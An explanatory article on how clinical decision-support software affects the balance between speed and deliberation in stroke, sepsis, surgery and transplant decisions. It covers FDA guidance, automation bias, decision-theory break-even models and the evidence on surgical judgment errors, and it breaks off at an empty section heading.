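# Speed and Deliberation in AI-Assisted Surgical and Emergency Decisions

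## Time-critical decisions and the software that advises on them

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient. Older systems follow fixed rules, for example to warn a doctor who orders a drug that the patient is allergic to it. Newer ones use machine learning to look for a blocked artery on a brain scan, or to estimate the chance that a patient will die after an operation. They return an answer within seconds, while a doctor working carefully through the same problem needs minutes, and sometimes days.

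A decision is time-critical if the patient's expected outcome would worsen materially in the time it takes to deliberate. Deliberation means consciously weighing the evidence, the alternatives and the patient's aims before acting. Fast software can sometimes resolve the conflict between urgency and deliberation.

### Three decisions

A woman reaches an emergency department unable to speak or lift her right arm. A clot is blocking one of the large arteries of her brain (a large vessel occlusion). A specialist could remove it by thrombectomy, which means passing a catheter through an artery, usually from the groin, up into the brain and pulling the clot out. The doctors have minutes to decide whether to send her for the procedure. *Decomposing door-to-needle time*, a 2025 paper on delays in stroke care, opens with the estimate that the brain loses about 1.9 million neurons in each minute of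 such a stroke. Guideline Central's pocket edition of the American stroke guideline, *AHA/ASA Early Management of Acute Ischemic Stroke 2026*, recommends restoring blood flow "as early as possible".

To remove a gallbladder through small incisions, a surgeon must clip and cut the cystic duct, the short tube that drains it. The common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut, runs close by, and inflammation can make the two hard to tell apart. The cut takes a second and cannot be undone. If the surgeon cuts the wrong duct, the patient may need reconstructive surgery. Surgeons therefore aim to first clear away enough tissue to see that only two structures enter the gallbladder, which is known as the "critical view of safety". In April 2025, the American College of Surgeons listed recognition of this view on operative video among the possible uses of generative AI.

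The last patient, a frail man of eighty-four with heart failure and bowel cancer, must decide whether to have a major operation. He has weeks to decide if the tumour is growing slowly, but may have only hours if it has obstructed the bowel. He could die of the cancer or of the surgery, or survive the surgery and never live at home again. Loftus, Tighe and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Surgical Decision-Making*, point out that patients' values differ, so no common standard can define the best choice.

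Three properties of these decisions are easy to confuse. Urgency is the expected harm to the patient from each further unit of time before action. Stakes are the difference between a good result and a bad one. Reversibility is how much of an action the clinicians can undo. All three patients face high stakes, so high stakes can't be what makes a decision urgent.

On the definition above, the decision to cut in the gallbladder operation is usually not time-critical, because nothing forces the surgeon to cut at a particular moment. While the patient is stable, the surgeon can stop, clear more tissue, call a colleague or switch to an open operation. Of the examples here, this is the one people are most likely to misclassify, because the cut takes only seconds and so the decision feels like the fastest. It can become time-critical if a vessel starts to bleed. The cut is also irreversible, which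 is a reason for more thought beforehand.

With the frail man, the mistake is the opposite one. Loftus and colleagues describe how the emotions around an acute surgical condition can create a sense of urgency and push surgeons towards futile operations. The surgeon is then under time pressure, with less time than they would choose to take, and some of that pressure comes from the people in the room rather than the disease. The surgeon can also revise a decision to wait for as long as the man's condition holds, but cannot undo an operation.

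The stroke is urgent, but part of the response is reversible. A hospital can call in the thrombectomy team and then send it home again, with only some lost sleep as a result. It can therefore make the call on much weaker evidence than it needs to start the treatment, which involves a puncture it cannot undo.

### Prediction, alert and recommendation

A prediction is an estimated probability. In its January 2026 guidance on decision-support software, the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, gives the example of an estimate of the risk of death and complications at 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for planning before the operation. An alert is a notice that a finding may be present, such as a text message about a possible stroke. A recommendation is a statement of what to do. One of the FDA's examples is software that names a specific antibiotic based on a patient's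 symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

The same calculation can produce a prediction, an alert or a recommendation. Suppose a model estimates the probability of a blocked artery at 0.7. If the screen shows "0.7", the output is a prediction. If a phone buzzes because 0.7 exceeds the designers' threshold of 0.5, it is an alert. If the phone shows "transfer for thrombectomy", it is a recommendation.

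The form of the software's output determines how much reasoning is left to the clinician. Someone who sees only a score of 0.7 has to judge whether it is high enough to matter and what to do about it. With a phone alert, the designers have already chosen the threshold, and with it how many false alarms to accept for each blocked artery that the software misses. A recommendation to transfer the patient also settles what to do, including things that no scan can show, such as whether this patient would want the treatment. In both cases, other people made these judgments earlier, for patients in general.

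A bare prediction leaves the most to the clinician. But *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* (2026) warns that a probability with two decimal places can look more certain than the data behind it justify.

The time available for a decision matters as well as the kind of output. The FDA contrasts the transplant estimate with software that uses near real-time measurements to predict death during an operation or hospital stay, and that is meant to guide an immediate escalation of care. Both predict death, but a transplant team has time to independently review the basis of the estimate and need not rely mainly on the estimate itself. The FDA says a clinician facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is "unlikely to have sufficient time" for such a review.

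### One stroke alert, from scan to treatment

The case of the woman with the stroke shows how time is spent. "Waiting" here means time when nobody is reasoning about her case, and "thinking" means time when somebody is. The alert software looks for a blocked artery on a CT angiogram, a scan that uses injected dye to make the arteries visible.

| Step | Without alert software | With alert software |
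| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain CT scan, then CT angiogram | Waiting, while staff scan her and a computer reconstructs the images | No change |
| Images sit in the radiologist's queue | Waiting | Shorter, if the hospital moves flagged scans forward |
| Radiologist reads the images | Thinking for the radiologist, waiting for the thrombectomy specialist | Still thinking for the radiologist, but the specialist already has a message |
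| Radiologist reaches the specialist | Waiting | The message has gone ahead of the call |
| Specialist reviews the images and weighs treatment | Thinking | No change, if the specialist uses the software as intended |
| Patient or family consents, team assembles, staff move her | Some of each | Can start earlier |

The row on the radiologist's reading is the important one because the specialist waits while the radiologist thinks. The software shortens that wait without shortening the reading. The first product of this class, the Viz.AI Contact application, works this way. When the FDA permitted its marketing, the agency said that the algorithm analyses the images and sends a text message to a neurovascular specialist while the first-line provider is still doing the standard review. The specialist can receive the message on a phone but still has to examine the images on a clinical workstation.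 FDA's decision summary, *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for ContaCT*, calls the software a "notification-only, parallel workflow tool". The entry for such software in FDA's *Product Classification* likewise limits the output to triage and notification.

This kind of alert cannot shorten many of the delays. Sarnecki, Mancuso-Marcello and colleagues (2026), in *CT-to-CT angiography time*, call the time between the plain scan and the angiogram an "easy target" for improvement. *Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT for rapid identification* (2026) proposes an alert from the plain scan alone, so that staff can prepare the treatment room before the angiogram is ready. The paper presents this alert as an addition to the angiogram, not a replacement for it. This fits the point about reversible steps, because staff can start preparing on the weaker evidence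 of the plain scan while waiting for the angiogram to decide on treatment.

Hospitals can sometimes start sooner without software. At one Japanese stroke centre, emergency physicians used to call the interventional specialist only after imaging. *Effect of early neuroendovascular team involvement in acute stroke protocol* describes a protocol the centre introduced in 2015 that let them call based on prehospital information. The centre thus made the same change from serial to parallel work by telephone.

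The same alert can also remove thinking. A specialist might act on the text message without properly examining the images, or a busy department might treat every unflagged scan as clear. FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter to health care providers, cited information from real-world use suggesting that some providers did not know what these products were for. The letter reminded them that an alert is not a diagnosis, that an unflagged scan may still show a blocked artery, and that some products cover only certain vessels. Whether the software removes waiting or thinking therefore depends partly on how the hospital uses it.

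### Fast and slow reasoning

Psychologists commonly distinguish fast, intuitive reasoning from slow, analytical reasoning. Fast reasoning is largely recognition. An experienced emergency doctor sees a drooping face and a fixed gaze and thinks of a stroke before being able to list the reasons. Slow reasoning goes step by step. In the version that dominates surgery, as Loftus and colleagues describe it, the surgeon lists the possible diagnoses, separates them by tests or by the response to a trial treatment, and then recommends a plan. Slow reasoning can still be wrong, because a surgeon who leaves the right diagnosis off the list can spend an hour weighing the wrong ones. Fast reasoning has its own typical errors. Mental shortcuts can, for instance, bias a surgeon towards operating when not operating would be better. The speed of the software is separate from the speed of the doctor's reasoning,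 because an estimate that arrives in two seconds can either prompt an hour of analysis or cut it short.

### Relying on software too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without giving due weight to contrary evidence. Aviation researchers described it first, according to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* The FDA divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which a clinician follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because no prompt came. Errors of omission are easier to overlook because silence doesn't look like advice. Suppose the stroke software sends no message about the woman who cannot speak. Her doctor has seen the classic signs of a blocked large artery but gives them too little weight, takes the lack of a message as reassurance, and lets her scan wait its turn.

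Overreliance is following wrong advice. For example, an overlay on the surgeon's screen might colour the common bile duct as if it were the cystic duct, and the surgeon might cut there. Underreliance is rejecting correct advice. A risk model might correctly place the frail man among patients who seldom survive the operation, but his surgeon might dismiss the estimate because the last patient of that age did well. Too many alerts can also cause underreliance. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025) describes how frequent, unspecific alerts wear down clinicians' trust. Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 analysis, which *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) summarises, called overreliance and underreliance the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation.

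Automation bias describes how a person reasons, while overreliance and underreliance depend on whether the advice was right. A surgeon who ignores contrary signs and accepts the software's label, which happens to be correct, has shown automation bias without overreliance, and probably nobody will notice. A doctor can also weigh the evidence properly and still follow wrong advice, because the advice was reasonable given what was known. A good outcome is therefore fairly weak evidence that the clinician reasoned well.

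The FDA's guidance states that automation bias increases when a situation calls for urgent action, because the user lacks time to consider other information. This is plausible, but the only source the guidance cites for it is a 2004 aeronautics conference paper by M. L. Cummings, which is weak support for a claim about hospitals.

### Which part of the elapsed time?

Evaluators of these products should ask which part of the elapsed time the software removes, since the total time saved does not show this. Suppose two hospitals each cut ten minutes from the time between a stroke patient's arrival and the puncture. Their records would show the same improvement even if one hospital had notified the specialist ten minutes sooner, while at the other the specialist had stopped checking the images before calling the patient in.

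In the frail man's case, much of the time that could be saved is spent on clerical work. Loftus and colleagues complain that traditional risk calculators require staff to collect and enter data by hand, and they propose models that draw directly on the electronic health record. This could leave more time for the surgeon and patient to talk, but the surgeon could also read out a percentage and move on without giving the man a chance to explain what he was hoping for.

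The gallbladder operation involves little delay that software could remove. An on-screen label might save the surgeon a few seconds of looking, but those seconds did the patient no harm. If such a label is worth having, it is because it catches a mistaken identification. It would then be most useful if it made the surgeon stop, which would lengthen the operation.

If further thought about the woman with the stroke would not change what the doctors do, she loses brain tissue while they think and gains nothing. A specialist who hears of her ten minutes sooner could start treatment five minutes earlier and use the other five for a second look at the scan, if that look is worth the delay.

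## When more thinking is worth the delay

Whether the stroke specialist should spend five minutes on a second look at the scan depends on how much the look would improve the decision, and on how much the woman would lose in the meantime. A simple inequality puts both on one scale. Let a be the probability that an instant recommendation is right, and h the probability that the decision is right after t minutes of deliberation. Let L be the patient's loss from a wrong choice, and c the cost of delay per minute. Deliberating is worthwhile if

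(h − a)L > ct

The left side is the harm that deliberation prevents on average, and the right side is the harm that the delay causes. They are equal at the break-even time, t = (h − a)L / c.

In a hypothetical case, an AI recommendation is correct 88% of the time (a = 0.88), a clinician who deliberates is correct 92% of the time (h = 0.92), a wrong decision causes 100 units of harm (L = 100), and each minute of delay causes 0.5 units (c = 0.5). Deliberation then prevents 4 units of harm on average, which equals the harm caused by eight minutes of delay. A clinician who can reach 92% accuracy in five minutes should therefore deliberate, while one who would need ten should follow the recommendation at once.

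Only minutes that postpone treatment count towards the delay, t. A specialist who studies the scan while the team assembles, for example, adds nothing to t.

The rule needs L and c in the same unit, which is difficult because L concerns a bad decision and c concerns a minute of delay. In *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (first published in 1991), Horvitz and Rutledge (2013) asked the decision-maker to imagine a cure that either works instantly or kills instantly. The decision-maker names the risk of death at which this cure would be as good as ordinary treatment at a given time. If someone would accept a higher risk to avoid treatment at ten minutes than at five, the difference measures the harm of those five minutes in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death.

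### Checking the machine's answer

Once a recommendation is on the screen, a clinician is more likely to check it than to start from nothing. Suppose there are two options, so that overturning a wrong answer always produces the right one. The check catches a share d of the machine's errors and wrongly overturns a share f of its correct answers. The gain in accuracy is

(1 − a)d − af

With L and c as before, and again with invented numbers, this gives:

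| Machine's accuracy (a) | Share of errors caught (d) | Share of correct answers overturned (f) | Change in accuracy | Break-even time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.02 | +4.2 points | 8.5 minutes |
| 0.88 | 0.2 | 0.02 | +0.6 points | 1.3 minutes |
| 0.88 | 0.1 | 0.02 | −0.6 points | None |
| 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.02 | −1.0 point | None |

Even a small rate of wrongly overturning the machine's correct answers (f) matters, because those answers far outnumber its errors. At an accuracy of 0.88, overturning 1% of the correct answers cancels the benefit of catching about 7% of the errors. A clinician who overturns 2% of the correct answers therefore makes the decisions worse unless they catch at least about 15% of the errors, even if the check takes no time.

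A clinician whose checks improve a mediocre machine's results can make a very good machine's results worse. With d at 0.5 and f at 0.02, checking stops helping once the machine is right more than about 96% of the time. Checks on accurate software can still be useful, but the clinician should demand stronger evidence before overruling it, which would lower f and probably d as well. Only experiments with clinicians can supply realistic values for d and f, and time pressure may change both.

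If there are more than two options, the gain is smaller, because the clinician can replace one wrong answer with another.

### How accuracy rises and levels off

The rule so far treats h as a fixed number, but h depends on how long the clinician thinks. The standard formal account of this is sequential sampling, which dates to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. Wald's test compares two hypotheses by taking observations one at a time. Each observation shifts the odds according to how much more probable it is under one hypothesis than under the other. The observer stops when the odds reach a limit set in advance.

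Psychologists use a continuous version of Wald's test, the drift-diffusion model, to describe human choices. A running total of noisy evidence moves between two boundaries, and the person chooses the option whose boundary it reaches first. *Evidence accumulation in a Laplace domain decision space* (2018) matches the parts of the model to Wald's test. The drift rate is the average evidence each moment adds, the gap between the boundaries reflects how much evidence the person needs before choosing, and the starting point is what the person believed beforehand.

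An observer who starts from even odds and chooses when the odds reach 10 to 1 will be right about 91% of the time. Waiting for 20 to 1 raises this to 95%, 40 to 1 to nearly 98%, and 80 to 1 to nearly 99%. Each doubling of the odds takes roughly the same number of extra observations but only halves the remaining errors, so equal amounts of extra time add less and less accuracy.

Clinical accuracy will often stop improving sooner, and at a lower level, than it would for Wald's observer, who can always take a fresh observation. A specialist looking at one scan eventually finds nothing new in it.

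Because of this levelling off, the best time to stop comes before the break-even time. Suppose deliberation can raise accuracy from 0.88 to at most 0.94, and every three minutes of it closes half of the remaining gap. With L and c as before, deliberation beats an instant decision for up to about 11 minutes. But the clinician does best to stop after four or five minutes, when the harm from another minute's delay would outweigh the benefit of the added accuracy. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018) explains that in laboratory tasks that reward correct choices, demanding more evidence usually raises the rate of reward at first and then lowers it.

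The best amount of evidence to require before deciding can change as time passes. Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model*, note that a constant threshold is optimal when noise and the penalty for delay are constant and evidence accumulates at one of only two average rates, depending on which answer is right. An emergency doctor usually doesn't know in advance how clear a case will be, so the last condition usually doesn't hold. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) shows that slow choices can be more accurate than fast ones, less accurate or just as accurate, depending on how the threshold changes over time. If people settle for less evidence as time passes, their slowest decisions are their least reliable, so an hour of argument over one patient may show only that the case was close.

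Horvitz and Rutledge applied the idea of stopping a calculation at the right moment to emergency medicine in an experimental program called Protos. It calculated upper and lower limits on the probability of a disease and tightened them step by step, estimating before each step whether the extra precision would be worth the delay.

In one case given to Protos, a patient suddenly developed very low blood pressure and a racing heart. The cause was either heart failure, which calls for a drug that removes fluid from the body, or a loss of blood volume, which calls for giving fluid, and the wrong treatment could kill the patient. Protos calculated for 115 seconds before recommending treatment for heart failure. It stopped then because every probability within its limits favored that choice. The researchers then changed the case by lowering the patient's blood pressure, which made the value of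 treating heart failure decay eight times as fast. Protos made the same recommendation after 30 seconds, before it had ruled out the other treatment, because further calculation was no longer worth the delay. At the faster rate, waiting 115 seconds would have reduced the treatment's value by about 60%.

These were simplified problems, and one author, an emergency physician, supplied the medical expertise. A modern computer would finish the calculations almost at once. The more lasting finding is how sensitive the results were to the harm from delay. In some cases a small change in that harm changed the recommended treatment, and in others greater urgency made the program deliberate longer.

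### What a minute costs in stroke

The figure of 1.9 million neurons a minute comes from Saver's calculation in *Time is brain--quantified* (2006). It combines a typical final stroke volume of 54 mL, a typical duration of ten hours and an average of 22 billion neurons in the forebrain. The result is an average rate over a whole stroke, calculated without comparing patients treated earlier and later. Saver also tried volumes from 19 to 100 mL, which alone would move the figure to between about 0.7 and 3.5 million. *Predictors of Infarct Growth in Patients with Large Vessel Occlusion* instead measured how much the dead tissue grew between two scans, and arrived at 3.0 million neurons a minute.

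A count of neurons can be used for c only if L is also measured in neurons. Studies of recovery are more useful here. Most report functional independence at 90 days, meaning the patient has at most a slight disability and needs no help. Legere, Mohamed and colleagues (2024), in *Success with incrementally faster times to endovascular therapy (SWIFT-EVT)*, pooled five studies of time to thrombectomy within six hours of the stroke. Each hour saved was associated with 22–25% higher odds of independence. Three of the studies reported absolute gains of 4.1 to 5.5 percentage points per hour. Dassen, van Es and colleagues (2025), in *Time to Endovascular Treatment and Clinical Outcome in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, found a steeper loss of 2.3 percentage points for each 15 minutes of delay among 423 patients with blocked large arteries.

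To put these into the rule, suppose that a wrong decision would lower the woman's chance of independence by 20 percentage points, and that deliberation would make the right decision 4 percentage points more likely. Both numbers are invented. Deliberation then raises her chance of independence by 0.8 points on average. That offsets 9 to 12 minutes of delay at the rates that Legere and colleagues report, and about five minutes at the rate from Dassen and colleagues. Delay does this much harm only if she has a clot to remove. If the chance of that is 0.7, the expected harm falls by 30%, and the five minutes become seven or eight.

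There is little doubt that delaying thrombectomy causes harm, because brain tissue without blood dies. It is less certain that these rates show the size of the effect, because none of the studies randomised patients to earlier or later thrombectomy. The data from Dassen and colleagues come from two randomised trials, but those trials randomised patients to drugs, not to treatment times.

Patients treated late can differ from those treated early in other ways. *Treatment time metrics and functional outcomes after endovascular thrombectomy* (Qiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024–2025 cohort of 288 patients at one Chinese hospital. Of those who had the procedure within four and a half hours, 46% became independent, compared with 16% of those who had it after six. Before adjustment, the late group's odds of independence were about a quarter of the early group's. After the researchers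 adjusted for stroke severity, tissue damage and other differences, the late group's odds were three-quarters of the early group's.

There is better causal evidence for alteplase, a drug that dissolves clots. *Door-to-Needle Optimization in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, a 2026 review, describes a pooled analysis of nine randomised trials with 6,756 patients. Alteplase multiplied the odds of a good outcome by about 1.75 when patients received it within 3 hours, and by about 1.26 when they received it between 3 and 4.5 hours. The benefit within each window is causal, because the trials randomised who got the drug. The drop between windows is weaker evidence about the effect of delay, because it comes from comparing people who arrived early with people who arrived late.

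The same analysis found that alteplase raised the risk of fatal bleeding by a similar factor however late patients received it. As the benefit shrinks and the danger remains, a doctor needs to be surer of the diagnosis before treating. Delay can therefore change which choice is right as well as how much good treatment does. Protos used a treatment threshold that rose as the treatment lost value.

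Specialised ambulances that can treat stroke patients on the way to hospital offer a closer test of speed itself. *Predictive Utility of Cerebral Blood Flow Transients in Experimental Stroke* cites a study in which patients received the clot-dissolving drug a median of 50 minutes after dispatch with such an ambulance, and 70 minutes without one. The group with the ambulance had less disability at three months, though the researchers again had to adjust for differences between the groups.

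Patients also vary widely around these averages. Among 94 people with a clot in a smaller branch (the M2 segment), Dassen and colleagues found no significant link between delay and outcome, though the group was small. In *Infarct Growth Rate Predicts Early Neurological Improvement in Ischemic Stroke*, the volume of damaged tissue in 407 patients had grown at a median of 3.6 mL an hour, but individual rates ranged from 0 to 288. The rates differ partly because neighbouring vessels supply the tissue better in some patients than in others.

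*Tissue clock-guided prediction and intervention of futile recanalization*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors should ask how much tissue they can still save, as well as how many hours have passed. But according to *Clinical Implications of Stroke Progressor Phenotypes*, also from 2026, a stroke's growth rate does not currently guide acute treatment. When doctors can't tell a fast stroke from a slow one, they have to use the average loss from delay, and the few very fast strokes pull that average well above what most patients would lose.

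### What an hour costs in sepsis

The harm caused by delay is much less settled for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Since 2013, New York State has required its hospitals to have methods for rapidly identifying and treating severe sepsis (Carreno, Nero and colleagues, 2023, *Three Year, Statewide, Assessment of Impact of Time to Sepsis Bundle Completion*). Estimates of how much this speed helps differ widely. *Systematic Review on the Effects of Prompt Antibiotic Treatment on Survival* cites a 2006 study by Kumar and colleagues in which mortality rose by 7.6% for each hour that septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, went untreated. It also reports that some later studies failed to confirm this.

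*Adverse effects of delayed antimicrobial treatment and surgical source control*, an analysis of 4,792 patients in German intensive care units, put the increase at 0.42% per hour. The hourly effect was similar in patients with and without shock, so shock alone doesn't explain the gap.

The time the rule allows for deliberation depends heavily on which estimate is used. Suppose that a wrong decision about antibiotics adds 10 percentage points to the risk of death, and that deliberation makes the decision 4 percentage points more likely to be right. If both estimates are read as percentage points of mortality, the rule allows nearly an hour of deliberation with the German estimate and three minutes with Kumar's.

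All of these figures are associations, and differences in how sick the patients were can distort them badly. In a Norwegian study, *Early diagnosis of sepsis in emergency departments, time to treatment*, 13.6% of patients who received antibiotics within an hour died within 30 days, against 5.9% of those who received them after two to three hours. Prompt antibiotics are unlikely to have caused the higher death rate, since doctors probably treated the sickest patients first.

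*Time-to-antibiotics and clinical outcomes in patients with sepsis and septic shock*, a study of 3,035 patients, found almost no unadjusted difference in mortality between those who got antibiotics within an hour and those who didn't. After adjustment, the early group had 22% lower odds of death. The reduction was 34% among patients with shock and not statistically significant among those without it. A doctor who is unsure whether a stable patient has an infection can therefore probably take some time to think, but has much less time when the patient is in shock.

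### Deadlines and other patients

Sometimes the harm from delay comes from missing a deadline rather than growing with each minute. In the United States, a transplant programme has an hour to decline an available donor organ or enter a "provisional yes", according to *Modify Organ Offer Acceptance Limit* (Hunter, 2023), a briefing for the board of the national transplant network. A programme whose patient is first in line also has an hour to answer before the organ can go to the next candidate, according to UNOS (2018), the organisation that runs the system. *Declined Organs for Liver Transplantation* gives a limit of 30 minutes for livers in the Eurotransplant system.

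For the patient offered the organ, a decision at minute 50 is little worse than one at minute 10, but a decision at minute 61 may come too late to get the organ. No single value of c describes this effect of delay. The surgeon should keep deliberating while it still helps, but leave a margin before the window closes. A provisional yes is useful because the programme can withdraw it later.

The rule leaves out the harm that delay does to other people. A kidney deteriorates in cold storage while hospitals consider it, and *Predicting offer burden to optimize batch sizes in simultaneously expiring kidney offers* reports that a quarter of transplanted kidneys had first been offered to at least 73 candidates. Hunter counted 811 times in 18 months when a US programme had accepted two livers for one candidate while it decided. Four-fifths of the livers these programmes turned down went to patients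 below the highest levels of urgency, partly because little time remained to place them. The briefing proposed allowing only one acceptance at a time.

### Information that arrives while one waits

A clinician who waits may get information that deliberation alone cannot provide, such as a blood result or a change in the patient. The value of that information is the chance that it will change the decision, multiplied by the harm that the change would avoid. A test that could not change the treatment therefore does not justify any delay, however accurate it is. Suppose a result due in 15 minutes has a 10% chance of changing the treatment, and the change would spare the patient 40 units of harm. The result is worth 4 units. If each minute of delay causes 0.5 units of harm, waiting causes 7.5 units, and the clinician should treat now. If each minute causes 0.1 units, waiting causes 1.5 units,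 and the clinician should wait.

*Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (2013) points out that in many urgent situations, further information about how the patient's state develops is irrelevant or would arrive only after someone has to act. This claim assumes that the doctor must either act fully or do nothing. If a hospital prepares the treatment room while it waits for the angiogram, getting that information delays treatment much less.

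Weighing a delay one minute at a time can mislead. If a blood result is ten minutes away, the next minute will bring nothing, so a doctor who looks only one minute ahead would never wait for it. Horvitz and Rutledge also found the opposite error in their system, Protos, which sometimes calculated that each further step was worthwhile while the patient's expected outcome kept getting worse. In other cases, its estimate of the value of another step fell to zero or below and later became positive again, so the researchers had it look several steps ahead.

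Waiting is more valuable when an act is irreversible, because anything learned afterwards comes too late to change the decision. If the surgeon operates on the frail man today, nothing learned next week about his heart or his wishes can affect that choice.

Using a single L also assumes that a wrong yes and a wrong no do equal harm. *Adjusted Donor Age* describes kidney transplants as usually successful, but a failed one can kill the patient or leave little chance of another. For the stroke team, a wrong no is worse. If a needless call does 5 units of harm instead of 100, the four-point gain from the first example justifies 24 seconds of deliberation before calling.

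In the gallbladder operation, c is close to zero while the patient is stable, so the break-even time has almost no upper limit. The surgeon should stop looking when another look is unlikely to show anything new.

### Accuracy for the patient at hand

An accuracy of 0.88 is an average over the patients used to test the software. The software might be 95% accurate for the four-fifths of patients who are typical and 60% accurate for the fifth who are unusual, perhaps because an old stroke or a metal clip has altered the scan. A check that catches half of the errors and overturns 2% of the correct answers still justifies a delay of about 8.5 minutes on average, but just over one minute for a typical patient and about 38 minutes for an unusual one.

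A clinician who can tell within a few seconds whether a patient is unusual would gain far more than one who gives every patient the same eight minutes. But unusual patients may be hard for the clinician to judge too. If the check catches only a tenth of the software's errors in these patients, the 38 minutes fall to less than six.

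## How surgeons and emergency doctors reason under time pressure

The accuracy gained from deliberation depends on why clinicians make mistakes. A few more minutes can help a clinician who hurried, because a second look may catch what the first one missed, but they do little for one who doesn't know what a finding means. Researchers have studied the causes of mistakes using surgeons' own accounts, patients' records and experiments with written cases.

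### The argument that surgical judgment is unreliable

Loftus and colleagues argue that surgeons often make decisions in conditions that make errors more likely. In an emergency, a surgeon may have to act before anyone can gather and analyse the relevant data. In less urgent work, surgeons have so many decisions to make that they have too little time for each. One study they cite found that intensive care specialists made about 56 decisions a day about patients and resources. In another, trainees left out potentially important data in all 157 intensive care cases they presented to their teams.

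Surgeons who lack time and information may rely on heuristics, or mental shortcuts, which can cause predictable errors called cognitive biases. Anchoring, for example, means holding on to a first impression despite later evidence against it.

The evidence for this argument is uneven. Loftus and colleagues cite an experiment with 34 undergraduates to support the claim that making many decisions in a row impairs judgment. A survey of 767 surgeons is more relevant. The surgeons read written cases of urgent surgical disease, and between 49% and 85% of them chose to operate, depending on the case. They disagreed about the same cases even though no real patient was waiting, so haste can't be the only cause of such disagreement.

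Loftus and colleagues also defend intuition. They describe an experiment in which people drew cards from four decks, two of them rigged against the player. After about 10 cards the players sweated when they reached for a bad deck, and after about 50 they favoured the good ones. They could explain the difference only after about 80. But every card gave the players immediate feedback, which clinicians often lack. *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?*, a review, describes interviews with 21 general practitioners who worked out of hours and complained that they seldom got feedback to learn from.

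### Where the figures on judgment errors come from

Loftus and colleagues support their case with two figures. The first is that diagnostic and judgment errors are the second most common cause of preventable harm to surgical patients, after technical errors. This comes from a 2002 audit by Healey, Shackford and colleagues, *Complications in surgical patients*, which covered 4,658 inpatients on four surgical services at a university hospital. The attending surgeon and other members of the service reviewed each complication and judged whether it was avoidable. They attributed almost half of the 1,495 complications to error and concluded that errors had contributed to 38 of 128 deaths. Filiberto, Efron and colleagues (2022) cite the same audit in *Personalized decision-making for acute cholecystitis* but give 4,743 patients.

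Any such ranking depends on what counts as a technical error. In a study of malpractice claims described by Harvard Medical School, the researchers counted errors of knowledge or judgment as technical if they led a surgeon to perform the wrong procedure or an inadequate one. A surgeon who cuts the common bile duct after mistaking it for the cystic duct has made an error of judgment, because the surgeon cut where they intended to. Another reviewer could reasonably classify the same injury as an error of technique.

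The second figure is that surgeons blame lapses in judgment for 32% of their major errors. It comes from Shanafelt, Balch and colleagues (2009), in *Burnout and Medical Errors Among American Surgeons*, who surveyed 24,922 members of the American College of Surgeons and received 7,905 replies. Of these surgeons, 700 said they were concerned that they had made a major medical error in the past three months. The researchers then asked them to pick the single greatest contributing factor:

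| Factor | Surgeons |
| --- | --- |
| Lapse in judgment | 217 |
| System issue | 103 |
| Stress or burnout | 89 |
| Lapse in concentration | 89 |
| Fatigue | 47 |
| Lack of knowledge | 31 |
| Other | 107 |

Self-reports like these show what surgeons believe about the errors they know of. Shanafelt and colleagues said they meant their question to capture events that surgeons had internalised as major errors, not to document actual events. The survey also didn't offer shortage of time as an answer. A surgeon who chose badly after two minutes' thought could have ticked judgment, stress or a system issue, so the survey can't show how many errors came from haste.

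It probably also undercounts errors caused by missing knowledge. Someone who still doesn't know the relevant fact may not realise there was an error, or may remember it as poor judgment. Burnout was strongly linked to reported errors, perhaps because exhausted surgeons make more errors or because they judge their own work more harshly. Hours worked and nights on call were not linked to reported errors after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

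Reading patients' records avoids relying on the surgeon's memory. *Judgment Errors in Surgical Care* (Marsh, Turrentine and colleagues, 2024) examined 170 patients at one institution who had died or had a complication within 30 days, and found errors of judgment in 31 cases, or 18%. But all of these patients had done badly, and knowing that makes a questionable decision look worse. The study also didn't count similar errors among patients who recovered, so it can't show how often such errors lead to harm.

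### Many biases, few measurements of harm

*Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings* (Aylmore, Agarwal and colleagues, *Annals of Surgery*, December 2025) is a systematic review of 21 studies, which together identified 38 biases and heuristics. About half of the studies were surveys, and six were experiments.

Few of the studies in the review measured harm. The review's abstract counts six that reported a negative effect on patients, while its discussion counts four that linked biases directly to complications or harm. Three of those four analysed real cases retrospectively. One, of 736 general surgery cases, found that anchoring and overconfidence were associated with deaths. Another, of 655 cases, linked anchoring to severe complications but found no significant link between severe harm and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs.

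Aylmore and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often attributed a bias to a case without examining what had caused it. This is a serious weakness, because a reviewer will readily see anchoring when a surgeon keeps to a first diagnosis and the patient dies, even though the same behaviour would have looked like experience had the diagnosis been right. Researchers in Ireland instead gave 73 surgeons written cases with details designed to provoke anchoring or confirmation bias, and found that the details did not significantly change the surgeons' decisions.

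Researchers have studied remedies even less. *Cognitive biases in surgery* (2023), an earlier review of 39 studies, found none that had tested a way to reduce bias. Aylmore and colleagues found two, neither of which measured results in patients. In one, a pilot study, neurosurgeons who completed an eight-week mindfulness course made fewer errors on a test of inattentional blindness (failing to see something unexpected in plain view). The other tested structured reflection with orthopaedic residents (doctors training as specialists).

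### Experiments that hurry doctors or slow them down

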